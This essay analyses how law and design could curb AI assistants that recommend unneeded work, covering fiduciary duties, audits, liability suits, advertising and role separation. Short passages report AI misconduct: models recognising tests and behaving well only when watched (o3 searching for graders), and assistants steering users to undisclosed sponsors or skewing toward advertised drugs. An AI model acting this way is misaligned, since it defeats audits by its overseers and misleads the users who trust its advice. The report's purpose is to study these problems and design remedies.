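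A practitioner's licence would work better than approval for a single use when a system makes many different decisions. A licensing board could supervise the system closely at first, permit more tasks as results came in, and receive complaints. It would also have a single body of records for a system that advises thousands of patients, whereas evidence about human doctors is scattered across their practices.

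But a licence would also encourage patients to trust the system and accept treatment they don't need. A board that judged the system against the average professional might approve a great deal of overtreatment. An AI dentist could then pass while recommending fillings to 28% of patients like the one in Zurich.

### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty concerns the reasons for advice more directly than an entry test does. The law requires fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, to put another person's interests ahead of their own in the matters entrusted to them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies that collect personal data have a similar relationship with their users, because users depend on them, can't see what the companies do, and have been invited to trust them. He concluded that these companies should owe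 users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor owes a patient.

The argument seems stronger for assistants than for the social networks Balkin mainly had in mind, because an assistant gives personal advice, as lawyers and doctors do. The duty would fall on the developer or operator, since a model can't owe anyone a legal duty. In the earlier formula, i* = b + m/c, the duty of loyalty mainly covers m/c, the part that arises from someone's gain, while a sincere error b falls more under the duty of care. Choosing a training signal that rewards unneeded work could be disloyal even if the resulting model has no motive when it talks to the shop owner.

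Aguirre, Dempsey, Surden and Reiner applied the idea to AI systems in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They call a system loyal to the extent that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the rest transparent and puts users' interests first. They suggest that loyal products could have a competitive advantage, but customers would have to recognise loyalty, which is hard when the product is a credence good.

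*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Benthall and Shekman, turns the duty into a procedure. The designer first studies the context, then identifies whom the system serves, then works out what is in those people's best interests. She can judge whether the system is loyal and careful only after these steps. The second step is difficult if the shop owner's assistant comes from a hosting company, because the company wants the assistant to serve it as well. The third step amounts to finding the informed-client benchmark.

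Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the best-known objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). The directors of a company such as Facebook owe duties to its shareholders, who profit when users spend more time on the site and reveal more about themselves. A duty to users would constantly conflict with these. A weak duty would leave the business model unchanged while making the company look trustworthy, and a strong one would require the company to give up much of its income, which Balkin hadn't proposed. Khan and Pozen also feared the idea would distract lawmakers from structural remedies, such as breaking up dominant companies.

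Balkin replied that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority over shareholders' interests, as environmental law already does. The example of American investment advisers supports his point, because they owe their clients a fiduciary duty even when they work for a listed company. A company can also change its legal form. The directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and it is weaker than a duty to put users first.

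These replies largely answer the legal objection, but the economic one remains. A company that profits from unneeded requests will interpret the duty narrowly, and users will seldom notice a breach. Loyalty would cost a company little if it is paid per resolved case, but a company that sells advertisements, the kind Khan and Pozen wrote about, would lose income. In either case, a court or regulator would need evidence of what the assistant recommends to people who don't need the thing recommended.

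### An audit with test clients

An auditor could get that evidence by adapting the dental experiment. She would build copies of small online shops, some with one fault and some with none, and check that several engineers, working independently, agree on the smallest repair each shop needs. She would then write to the assistant from an ordinary account, posing as the shop's owner. For a healthy site, she could ask for a check-up, the closest equivalent to the Zurich patient's visit. Before starting, she would define an unneeded recommendation, for example as any work beyond what the engineers agreed on. She could then compare how often the assistant makes such recommendations for healthy sites with the dentists' 28%.

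She can't simply replace 180 dentists with 180 conversations about one shop. The dentists were different people, whereas the assistant is the same model each time, and it may do well on one fault and badly on another. With k cases and n conversations about each, the standard error of the estimated rate is

√(s²/k + v/(kn)),

where s is the standard deviation of the true rate between cases and v is the average variance within a case. If the average rate is 28% and s is 30 percentage points, v is about 0.11.

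| Design | Conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case, 180 conversations | 180 | 30 points |
| 60 cases, 3 conversations each | 180 | 4.6 points |
| 180 cases, 1 conversation each | 180 | 3.3 points |

The auditor should therefore spend her money on more cases rather than more repetitions. She can also vary one detail at a time, such as the owner's apparent knowledge or an instruction to sell hosting. In the dental study, dentists recommended treatment to the student 11 percentage points less often when he mentioned the website, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers would have needed about 275 visits per group, instead of 45, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. That many visits would be impractical for one patient, but an auditor could easily run that many tests on an assistant.

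The auditor can also test for undertreatment. Gottschalk and colleagues left it out because leaving a patient's real disease untreated for the length of the study would have been unethical, but an auditor can leave a copy of a website broken without harming anyone. She should include shops that need a rebuild or a security repair, because otherwise an assistant could pass by always recommending no work.

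A difference between groups would be weaker evidence of motive than it is for dentists. A change of wording can make a model less accurate, as Gourabathina and colleagues found with medical cases, whereas the patient's clothes couldn't make his X-ray harder to read. The audit also works only where independent experts agree on the right answer. It would miss an assistant that fits its proposals to what it remembers about the owner's budget, because a new account has no history.

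The most serious limit of audits is that models can recognise tests. The dentists didn't know researchers were recording their advice, but a model may recognise a test because the shop has no customers or its only fault is suspiciously neat. Versions of o3 did search for traces of a grader. If a model recommends unneeded work to 28% of real owners but recognises three quarters of the tests and behaves well in them, the auditor measures a rate of 7%. A developer can also produce this gap by accident, by training on published test cases.

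More realistic test shops would help, and some owners might lend their real shops. A better check is to draw a random sample of past consultations from the developer's logs, with the owners' permission, and have engineers diagnose those sites again. If the engineers find far more unneeded recommendations than in the test, the test is probably missing something, though real shops may also be harder to diagnose. The auditor would need a legal right to see the logs. Checking 300 consultations at two hours per site would take 600 hours. A developer large enough to face the Illinois audit could easily pay for that.

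## Liability for unnecessary recommendations

An audit can show how often an assistant recommends unneeded work, but the shop owner would probably have to sue to get her money back. Clients can sue human professionals for malpractice (negligence in professional work), and the risk of paying damages gives professionals a reason to be careful. By December 2026 many people had sued AI developers in American courts over what chatbots told them. The prominent cases concern deaths and psychological harm, and a claim about an unneeded website rebuild would face difficulties that those cases don't.

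### What the owner would have to prove

A malpractice claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, damage, and a causal link between the breach and the damage. Suppose the owner paid 3,000 dollars for the rebuild, of which 200 went to the company behind the assistant and the rest to a new host and other suppliers.

The owner can easily show that a web designer owed her a duty, because she hired him to advise her. It is less clear that an AI developer owes her one. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI argues it shouldn't have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. A duty to protect strangers goes further than a duty to advise a customer competently, so a win for OpenAI on that point wouldn't settle the owner's case.

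To prove breach, the client must show that the advice fell below what a reasonably competent professional would have given. This standard is easier for an adviser to meet than the informed-client benchmark. If many web designers would also have proposed a rebuild, the advice was wrong but perhaps not negligent. A Zurich dentist who filled the healthy patient's tooth could point out that 28% of his colleagues would have done the same, although the treatment guidelines would count against him. With an assistant, a court would also have to decide whether to compare it with web designers or with other assistants, which may have the same tendencies.

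Causation depends on the benchmark, because the owner must show that she would have refused the rebuild had she known about the caching option. In Canterbury v. Spence (1972), a US federal appeals court held that a patient whose doctor hadn't disclosed a risk must show that a prudent person in her position would have declined the treatment if properly informed. The court distrusted the patient's own testimony because hindsight affects it. An owner's testimony that she never wanted a new theme has the same problem, especially if she told the assistant that she was tired of the old one.

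Her loss is real but hard to measure, because she now has a fast site with a new design, and a court would probably deduct its value to her from any damages. Common-law courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence, though they make exceptions for claims against some professional advisers. She could sue for breach of contract instead, but the terms of service may limit the developer's liability.

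Even a strong claim may not be worth bringing. If an engineer charges 2,000 dollars for an expert report and a lawyer charges more than 1,000, she loses money by winning, because in the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers. Most owners would never get that far, since the site works and they don't know that they have a claim. If 10% of them find out, 5% of those sue and half of those win, the developer pays in one case out of 400. Its expected cost for a 3,000-dollar loss is then

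0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 3,000 = 7.50 dollars.

A court would have to award 400 times the loss to make the developer bear the full cost of its advice.

### Who answers for the assistant

An AI assistant owns nothing and has no legal personality, so a claim over an unnecessary recommendation has to be brought against the developer, the business that deploys the assistant, or a professional who supervises it.

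In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible after the chatbot on its website misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded the customer about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. As in the owner's case, bad advice caused a small financial loss. But the tribunal could check the chatbot's answer against the airline's published policy, and no published policy states whether a particular website needs a rebuild.

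Businesses can use contracts to try to avoid such claims. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent.

A web designer who presents an assistant's draft plan to the owner is as responsible for it as if he had written it himself. This gives him a reason to check the plan, and he understands servers well enough to do so. The check is less reliable if he shares the assistant's mistake or approves fifty plans a day.

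The developer is in the best position to correct the assistant but may not have the money to pay damages. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the companion-app company Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer in a court-supervised sale. A large judgment is little deterrent to a company close to bankruptcy, because the company can't pay more than it has.

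### Negligence, product liability and the European directive

In a negligence claim, the owner might argue that the developer acted carelessly by training the assistant on users' ratings and ignoring testers who noticed the resulting advice. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays when a defect injures someone, even if it took every reasonable precaution. This seems to suit a trained habit of recommending more work, which may be unintended and whose origin is hard for an outsider to trace. But the law usually defines a defect in terms of safety, and an unneeded rebuild can be safe.

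The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, whether or not the supplier charges for it, and calls a product defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a date corrected from December 9 by the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025). Older products stay under the previous rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. This matters for AI assistants because their developers update them often.

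The directive allows compensation only for certain kinds of damage. The owner's position would be roughly as follows for each loss if a defect in the assistant caused it.

| Loss during the rebuild | Covered? |
|---|---|
| 3,000 dollars and a month of the owner's time | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A corrupted database of the shop's customers | No, because she uses the data professionally |
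| A ruined server that only the shop used | No, because she uses it exclusively for business |
| Deleted family photos | Yes, as private data |
| A medically recognised psychological injury | Yes, as personal injury |

If a company owns the shop, it can't claim, because the directive protects only natural persons. A business that sells an assistant under its own brand counts as its manufacturer and can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person for losses the directive covers. Compensation includes the financial consequences of an injury. Unlike an unneeded rebuild, an unneeded operation can therefore lead to a claim, because it injures the patient and her bills follow from the injury.

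The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in the second half of 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that other claims remain a matter for national law, under which proving that an AI system malfunctioned and who was responsible is complex in each case. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were split over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Britain may adopt strict liability for software too. *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (Legal 500, 2026) describes a Law Commission proposal to treat software and AI systems as products, which is open for consultation until January 14, 2027.

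### Lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

American law is less settled on whether a chatbot is a product. In a case against Character.AI, Megan Garcia alleged that its chatbots had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026, before any trial, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, on terms that were not immediately available (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

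In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, again arguing, among other things, that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that product liability in California has covered tangible products and not services, and that courts are deciding whether to extend it to features of social media platforms.

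About a dozen cases against OpenAI are proceeding together in San Francisco, after a judge ordered them coordinated in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the families were still fighting the case in December. In a related federal case, a judge ruled in April that the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, could sue OpenAI while a state case on behalf of his mother's estate continues. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

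Two suits over health advice come closer to malpractice. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT designed a 25-day plan for her to stop her seizure medication and advised her to hide this from a doctor. She died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) notes that the allegations are unproven. In the other suit, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Both suits are about too little medical care, and a patient who had an unneeded scan and felt fine afterwards has much less reason to sue.

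Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from civil claims when a professional uses their system to serve a client, provided the developers disclose enough about how the system works. The RISE Act relies on the professional to catch bad advice. Either bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by early January 2027.

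### How liability can increase overuse

The main argument against relying on liability is that it can cause the overuse it is meant to prevent. Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order care mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

*Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, measures how patients' right to sue for malpractice affects their care. In the US military health system, active-duty personnel couldn't sue over their treatment at a military hospital, but their relatives could sue over their own treatment there. Both groups could sue a civilian hospital. When the hospital on a base closed, more service members went to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. Their relatives also moved to civilian hospitals, but they could already sue. Frakes and Gruber compared how the two groups' care changed, which removes other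 differences between military and civilian hospitals as long as those differences affect both groups alike.

"Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity" estimates that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This is good evidence that liability leads doctors to provide some care of little value. The estimate doesn't cover outpatient care, where many unnecessary tests and referrals happen.

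Developers might respond more strongly than doctors, because telling a user to see a doctor costs them almost nothing. Let an untreated illness cost the patient the equivalent of a million dollars and a visit to the doctor 200. An informed patient would go if her chance of having the illness were above 200/1,000,000, or 1 in 5,000. Now let the developer expect to pay 5,000 dollars for each illness its assistant misses, because few patients sue and fewer win, and lose one cent in annoyed users for each referral. It would refer everyone whose chance of illness exceeds

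0.01/5,000 = 1 in 500,000.

The developer is a hundred times more cautious than the patient would want, even though it pays for only half a percent of the harm from a missed illness. It would also have to pay the same share of the cost of each visit, or one dollar, for its threshold to match the patient's.

Nobody seems to have measured whether lawsuits make assistants recommend more care. Some models recommended unneeded care more often than physicians did, but length bias or cautious raters could explain that without lawsuits. OpenAI's reaction to the Wan case is consistent with defensive behaviour. Its spokesperson said that newer models were better at identifying situations that need urgent attention, which would be an improvement if the extra referrals go to people who need them.

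The remedy Wan's parents have in mind would go further. Their lawyers note that OpenAI's Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice lower authority. They argue that medication advice deserved the same hard limit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Such a limit might have saved Wan. It would also send people to a pharmacist or doctor to ask whether to take a tablet with food, and OpenAI says that over 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week.

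A developer can reduce its risk of liability in other ways. Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which prevents both harm and needless advice. A developer could also attach the same warning to every answer. This might cause few needless visits, but it wouldn't help users judge whether they need a doctor.

### Remedies for small losses

Public authorities can bring cases that no single customer would, and the sums can be much larger. *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay one young user 6 million dollars, while Meta agreed to pay more than 18 billion dollars in a settlement with 52 attorneys general. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and many of their claims resemble those against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix,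 *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

An attorney general who sues over a deceptive practice doesn't have to prove what every customer would have chosen. If an operator instructs its assistant to tell people that they need new hosting whatever the fault, the instruction is strong evidence. A habit the assistant picked up in training is harder to prosecute because there is no written instruction to point to. The shop owner may also fall outside consumer law, particularly in Europe, where a consumer is someone buying for purposes outside her trade. A patient or a homeowner would have better protection.

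Collective actions spread the cost of a lawyer and an expert over many claims, but they are difficult because one owner needed only the caching option while another did need a new host. Sampling could help estimate the total loss. If engineers examined 300 randomly chosen customers' sites and found that 28% had bought unneeded work, the standard error would be about 2.6 percentage points. If 100,000 customers had each paid the developer 200 dollars, a court could estimate that they spent about 5.6 million of the 20 million dollars on unneeded work. The court still wouldn't know which customers had been misled, and dividing the money equally would give everyone 56 dollars, including those who needed the work.

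Companies can also block such actions with terms that require customers to arbitrate individually. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' proposed class action against Microsoft to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. A court might send a claim against OpenAI to arbitration, because the users had accepted OpenAI's terms.

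A refund avoids most disputes about damage. The coordinated cases against OpenAI also rely on California's unfair competition law (Mealey's, *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026)). A private plaintiff who wins under that law can generally recover money the defendant took from her, but not damages. The owner could get back the $200 she paid for the assistant, but not the $2,800 she paid to others. Refunds also deter little when few customers claim them. If a tenth do, an average margin of 40 falls to 36, and the expert in the earlier model induces 1.8 extra services instead of 2.

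Statutory damages are fixed sums that a claimant receives for a violation without having to prove her loss. US telemarketing law, for example, allows 500 dollars for an unlawful call. A similar sum could make a small claim worthwhile, but only if the violation is easy to recognise. It could therefore work for an undisclosed commission, but usually not for an unneeded recommendation, because someone has to diagnose the website before anyone knows that there was a violation. At 500 dollars each, a million unneeded recommendations would also cost a developer 500 million dollars, and that risk might lead it to make its assistant refuse to recommend repairs at all.

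### Conversation logs as evidence

A conversation with an assistant leaves a complete, dated transcript, whereas a patient who sues her doctor usually has to rely on her memory and the doctor's notes. Wan's parents can cite what ChatGPT told her on particular days, and the complaint includes a count of 10,761 messages in September 2025 to show how much she relied on it. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT.

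The shop owner's log would record what she told the assistant, whether it read her server's settings, and whether it ever mentioned caching. If the assistant had read that caching was off and still proposed a rebuild, she would have good evidence of a breach. The log could also help the developer, for instance if she had asked for a modern design. It wouldn't show what she would have chosen if informed. An expert could get closer to that by resubmitting her first message with the caching fault stated and recording what other owners choose when they see both options.

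An expert can also rerun the conversation without a suspect instruction in the system prompt to see whether that instruction caused the proposal. This requires access to the old model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, a day after the estimated date of Wan's death, so users could no longer test it there.

The developer or operator controls most of this evidence. A user can normally save her own conversations, but she doesn't have the system prompt, any hidden reasoning or other customers' conversations, which would show whether the assistant recommends rebuilds to everybody. Under the new European directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order disclosure, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective, though the defendant can rebut this. These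 rules would help the owner a great deal, but the directive doesn't cover losses like her wasted 3,000 dollars.

American courts can order disclosure in a wider range of cases. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in the copyright litigation brought by *The New York Times* and others. A much smaller sample would be enough to estimate how often an assistant recommends unneeded work. But those users haven't agreed to let lawyers read their conversations, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote about an illness or a failing business.

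Keeping logs for longer also carries a risk, because companies can use them for purposes other than settling disputes. Tech Justice Law's *April 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* (2026) describes a class action, since withdrawn, that accused Perplexity, Meta and Google of disclosing chatbot transcripts to target advertising. A rule that made developers preserve the owner's conversation as evidence would therefore have to stop them from using it to sell her hosting.

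## Separating advice from execution and from sales

Role separation is a rule or design that prevents whoever advises on a service from also profiting from providing it. For example, a company that sells no hosting has no reason to use the shop owner's conversation to sell her any. Separation reduces the adviser's margin m to zero in the formula i* = b + m/c, leaving only his sincere error b. Unlike audits and lawsuits, it can work even if nobody ever finds out that a job was unneeded.

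### Doctors who sold the drugs they prescribed

In Europe and North America, doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacists sell them, but in much of East Asia doctors traditionally did both. Drugs once brought in more than 40% of revenue at many Korean clinics, according to *Pharmacist Workforce at Primary Care Clinics*. The national insurer paid a set price for each drug, and doctors kept the difference if they bought it for less.

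Korea prohibited doctors from dispensing drugs in 2000. *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing* reports that doctors then prescribed fewer drugs overall and fewer antibiotics for viral illnesses. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so informed patients would have wanted the reduction in antibiotics.

Taiwan began separating the prescribing of drugs from their sale in 1997 but let clinics keep selling them if they employed a pharmacist. Many physicians brought a pharmacy into their practice, so the policy failed to control drug costs. By one estimate, physicians who owned pharmacies prescribed 7.6% more drugs than those who didn't. That figure measures only the effect of ownership, and both groups may have prescribed too much because they believed the drugs would help.

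Other clinics complied in a way that may have changed little. *Application of Concentration Ratios to Analyze the Phenomenon of "Next-Door" Pharmacy* (Chen, Chou and Hwang, 2006) identified 811 clinics whose patients took at least 99% of their outside prescriptions to a single pharmacy. That pharmacy may just have been the nearest one, but a pharmacist who depends on one clinic is unlikely to question its prescriptions. *Why Do Hospitals and Clinics in Taiwan Not Release Prescriptions?* (Sher and Chen) found that clinics were less willing to send a prescription elsewhere when they stood to earn more from filling it themselves.

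Separation also had drawbacks. Korean doctors went on strike, and the government raised their fees by as much as 44% to settle the dispute. Patients had to go to a second place for their drugs. Antibiotic use also kept growing for other reasons. It rose from 15.9 to 24.2 daily doses per 1,000 people between 2002 and 2013, according to *Changes in Antimicrobial Usage Patterns in Korea* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2018), though it might have risen further without the ban.

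### Four forms of separation

| What to separate | What this removes | What this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The companies that advise and execute | The adviser's revenue from the work and its reward for completing it | Referral payments, shared habits, the adviser's interest in longer conversations |
| The models within one company | Some shared habits, if their training differs | The company's revenue and its choice of which versions to release |
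| The training rewards | The adviser's reward for completing later jobs | The company's revenue, habits from training text |
| Answers from advertising or shopping | Sponsors' direct influence on the answer | Income from each extra message, engagement training, habits |

A hosting company could run two copies of one model and call them "adviser" and "engineer". The copies would have the same habits, so if the engineer tends to propose rebuilds, the adviser will tend to approve them. Two differently trained models might disagree more often, but they would still have the same owner. If the company compares pairs of versions and keeps the pair that brings in the most money, it may end up with an adviser that sends the engineer plenty of work.

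Separate training rewards for advising and for doing the work address the cause most directly, because an adviser that earns no reward from later jobs has nothing to gain by creating them. But outsiders can't see the rewards. They can more easily check that two companies have different owners, though separate companies can still pay each other for referrals.

Advertisers can also reach an assistant without paying its developer. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that deliver ads to assistants through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. If an assistant looks up hosting prices through such a server, the server's operator can earn money from an ad in the result, even if the assistant's developer sells no ads. According to the paper, commercial content in a model's context changes which products the model chooses, but a "Sponsored" label makes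 it less likely to choose the labelled item.

None of these arrangements makes the owner less trusting, so she may still order whatever an independent adviser proposes by mistake.

### An adviser and an executor for the slow website

Suppose one company's assistant diagnoses the slow website and another company's assistant does the work. The executor earns a fee for every job. The adviser's pay depends only on whether the job it recommended proves necessary. It receives 20 dollars if so and loses 30 dollars if not. If the adviser thinks the rebuild is necessary with probability p, it can expect to earn

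20p − 30(1 − p) = 50p − 30

by recommending it. This is positive only if p is above 60%. That is the right threshold for an owner who would pay 3,000 dollars for the rebuild and lose 5,000 dollars by going without one she needed, since 3,000/5,000 is 60%.

The right deduction depends on the job. If repairing a possible security hole costs 200 dollars and a break-in would cost 10,000, the owner wants the repair even at a 2% chance that she needs it. With a 30-dollar deduction, the adviser would keep quiet about a hole that had a 50% chance of being real. For the adviser to recommend the repair at 2%, the deduction would have to be about 41 cents. A single score for "necessary" jobs therefore makes the adviser too cautious about cheap repairs that prevent large losses.

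To estimate p, the adviser needs to read the server's settings and measure page load times, because the owner's complaint alone is not enough. It can do both with read-only access.

Somebody also has to check whether the job was necessary, because a fast new site doesn't prove that it was. The executor should keep a copy of the old site so that an independent tester can turn on caching there. If the copy becomes fast, the owner didn't need the rebuild and the adviser loses 30 dollars. Running this test before the rebuild would be even better. The executor shouldn't do the testing, because it earns more when large jobs appear necessary. The tester should also check some of the sites for which the adviser recommended nothing, since otherwise nobody would ever catch the adviser missing a fault. The tester can only try remedies that somebody has thought of, so if nobody thinks of caching, the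 rebuild will pass as necessary.

The executor can still induce demand for its own work, for example by telling the owner halfway through a job that her theme needs replacing too. To prevent this, it should do only the jobs on the adviser's list and send new findings to the adviser. A written list probably helps, because in Qu and colleagues' paired scenarios Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch.

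Suppose the executor pays the adviser's company a referral fee of f dollars per job, and the company trains the adviser using its total income as the reward. The adviser then recommends the rebuild whenever p is above (30 − f)/50.

| Referral fee | Chance of need above which the adviser recommends the rebuild |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| $10 | 40% |
| $25 | 10% |
| More than $30 | It always recommends it |

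A 10% commission on a $3,000 rebuild would be $300, ten times the amount needed to remove all restraint. A ban on referral fees would also have to cover payments in kind, such as free computing or customers referred in return. These are hard for outsiders to detect, as is any arrangement between a Taiwanese clinic and the pharmacy next door.

### Promises to keep advertising out of answers

The best-known promise of separation concerns advertising. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 16, 2026) sets out a principle of "answer independence", under which ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are always separate and clearly labelled. OpenAI also promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying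 "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

OpenAI says its system chooses ads using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and her past interactions with ads. The advertising system therefore uses information about the conversation, but information about the ads is not supposed to affect the answer. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

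Other developers have made similar or stronger promises. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviews their official documents and finds that Microsoft also separates ads from the answer. Anthropic says that Claude will have no ads and no product placements the user didn't ask for. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini assistant. Google does, however, show ads in its AI search.

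Outsiders have only partly checked OpenAI's promise. SE Ranking, a marketing-software company, sent ChatGPT about 50,000 commercial prompts in July 2026 and saw an ad on 26% of them, always below the answer. Search Engine Land's *Study* reports that the answer cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63% of these cases and named its brand in 4.44%. In Google's AI Mode, advertisers were cited as sources in 11.53% of placements, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*.

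The low figures are what we would expect if the barrier works, but they don't prove that it does, because nobody knows how often the same answers would have named those brands without the ads. If that rate were 2%, then 4.44% would suggest influence. An academic audit by Emma Lurie and three colleagues collected 3,602 ads using 91 simulated accounts and found the ads "clearly separated" from the answer text, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That confirms the promise about layout, but the answers could still favour advertisers.

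A better test is possible because OpenAI lets free users turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. Researchers could send the same prompts from free accounts with and without ads and count how often the answers name the advertisers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5%, they would need about 6,700 prompts in each group, far fewer than SE Ranking used. The test would miss any influence through training, because that would affect both groups. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also says that users can't audit the answers without access to the training data and process.

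A recent medical experiment shows what could happen if advice weren't kept separate from advertising. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models 33 clinical cases, sometimes with a labelled drug advertisement just before the case. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) reports that the models selected the advertised drug 48% of the time with the ad and 35% without it. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds*, ads for inferior drugs generally didn't sway the models, and the models mentioned the ad in only about 30% of a subset of written answers. The ads therefore mostly shifted choices between reasonable treatments, which a check for medical errors wouldn't detect.

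The experiment didn't test ChatGPT's advertising system, which is supposed to keep ads separate from answers. But OpenAI's January post suggests users may soon be able to ask about an ad directly. If the same model answers them in the same conversation, the ad will be in its context when the user returns to her original problem. OpenAI could avoid this by handling questions about ads in a separate conversation.

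Shopping strains the barrier in the same way. When users in Wu and colleagues' experiments asked to buy from a brand that wasn't a sponsor, every model suggested a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 always did. The models also often failed to disclose the sponsorship, at reported rates of 89% for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Their instructions included the sponsor's interest, so the results show how an assistant may behave without a barrier. Users can't be relied on to notice, since fewer than one in five participants in Salvi and colleagues' book experiments realised that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, as Salvi told Swissinfo in *Swiss shoppers trust chatbots. Should they?*.

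Even a perfect barrier leaves the company with a reason to prolong conversations, and ad revenue is growing. OpenAI reported on August 31, 2026, that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of 1 billion dollars a year, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). The promise not to optimise for time spent addresses this incentive, but neither SE Ranking's study nor the academic audit tests whether the company keeps it.

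A company that separates advertising from advice can also loosen that separation. OpenAI said in February that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. In April it stopped blocking them by default in conversations involving medical, legal and financial advice, although conversations about personal health remain off limits. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI has updated the February announcement three times without changing the original statement. The April change affects where ads appear, not what the answers contain, but a promise about answers is also only a policy that the company can change.

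### When one model reviews another's work

A model that checks another's work has to recognise what is unneeded. The best evidence on this comes from programming. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful changes to software by 18 models. They removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

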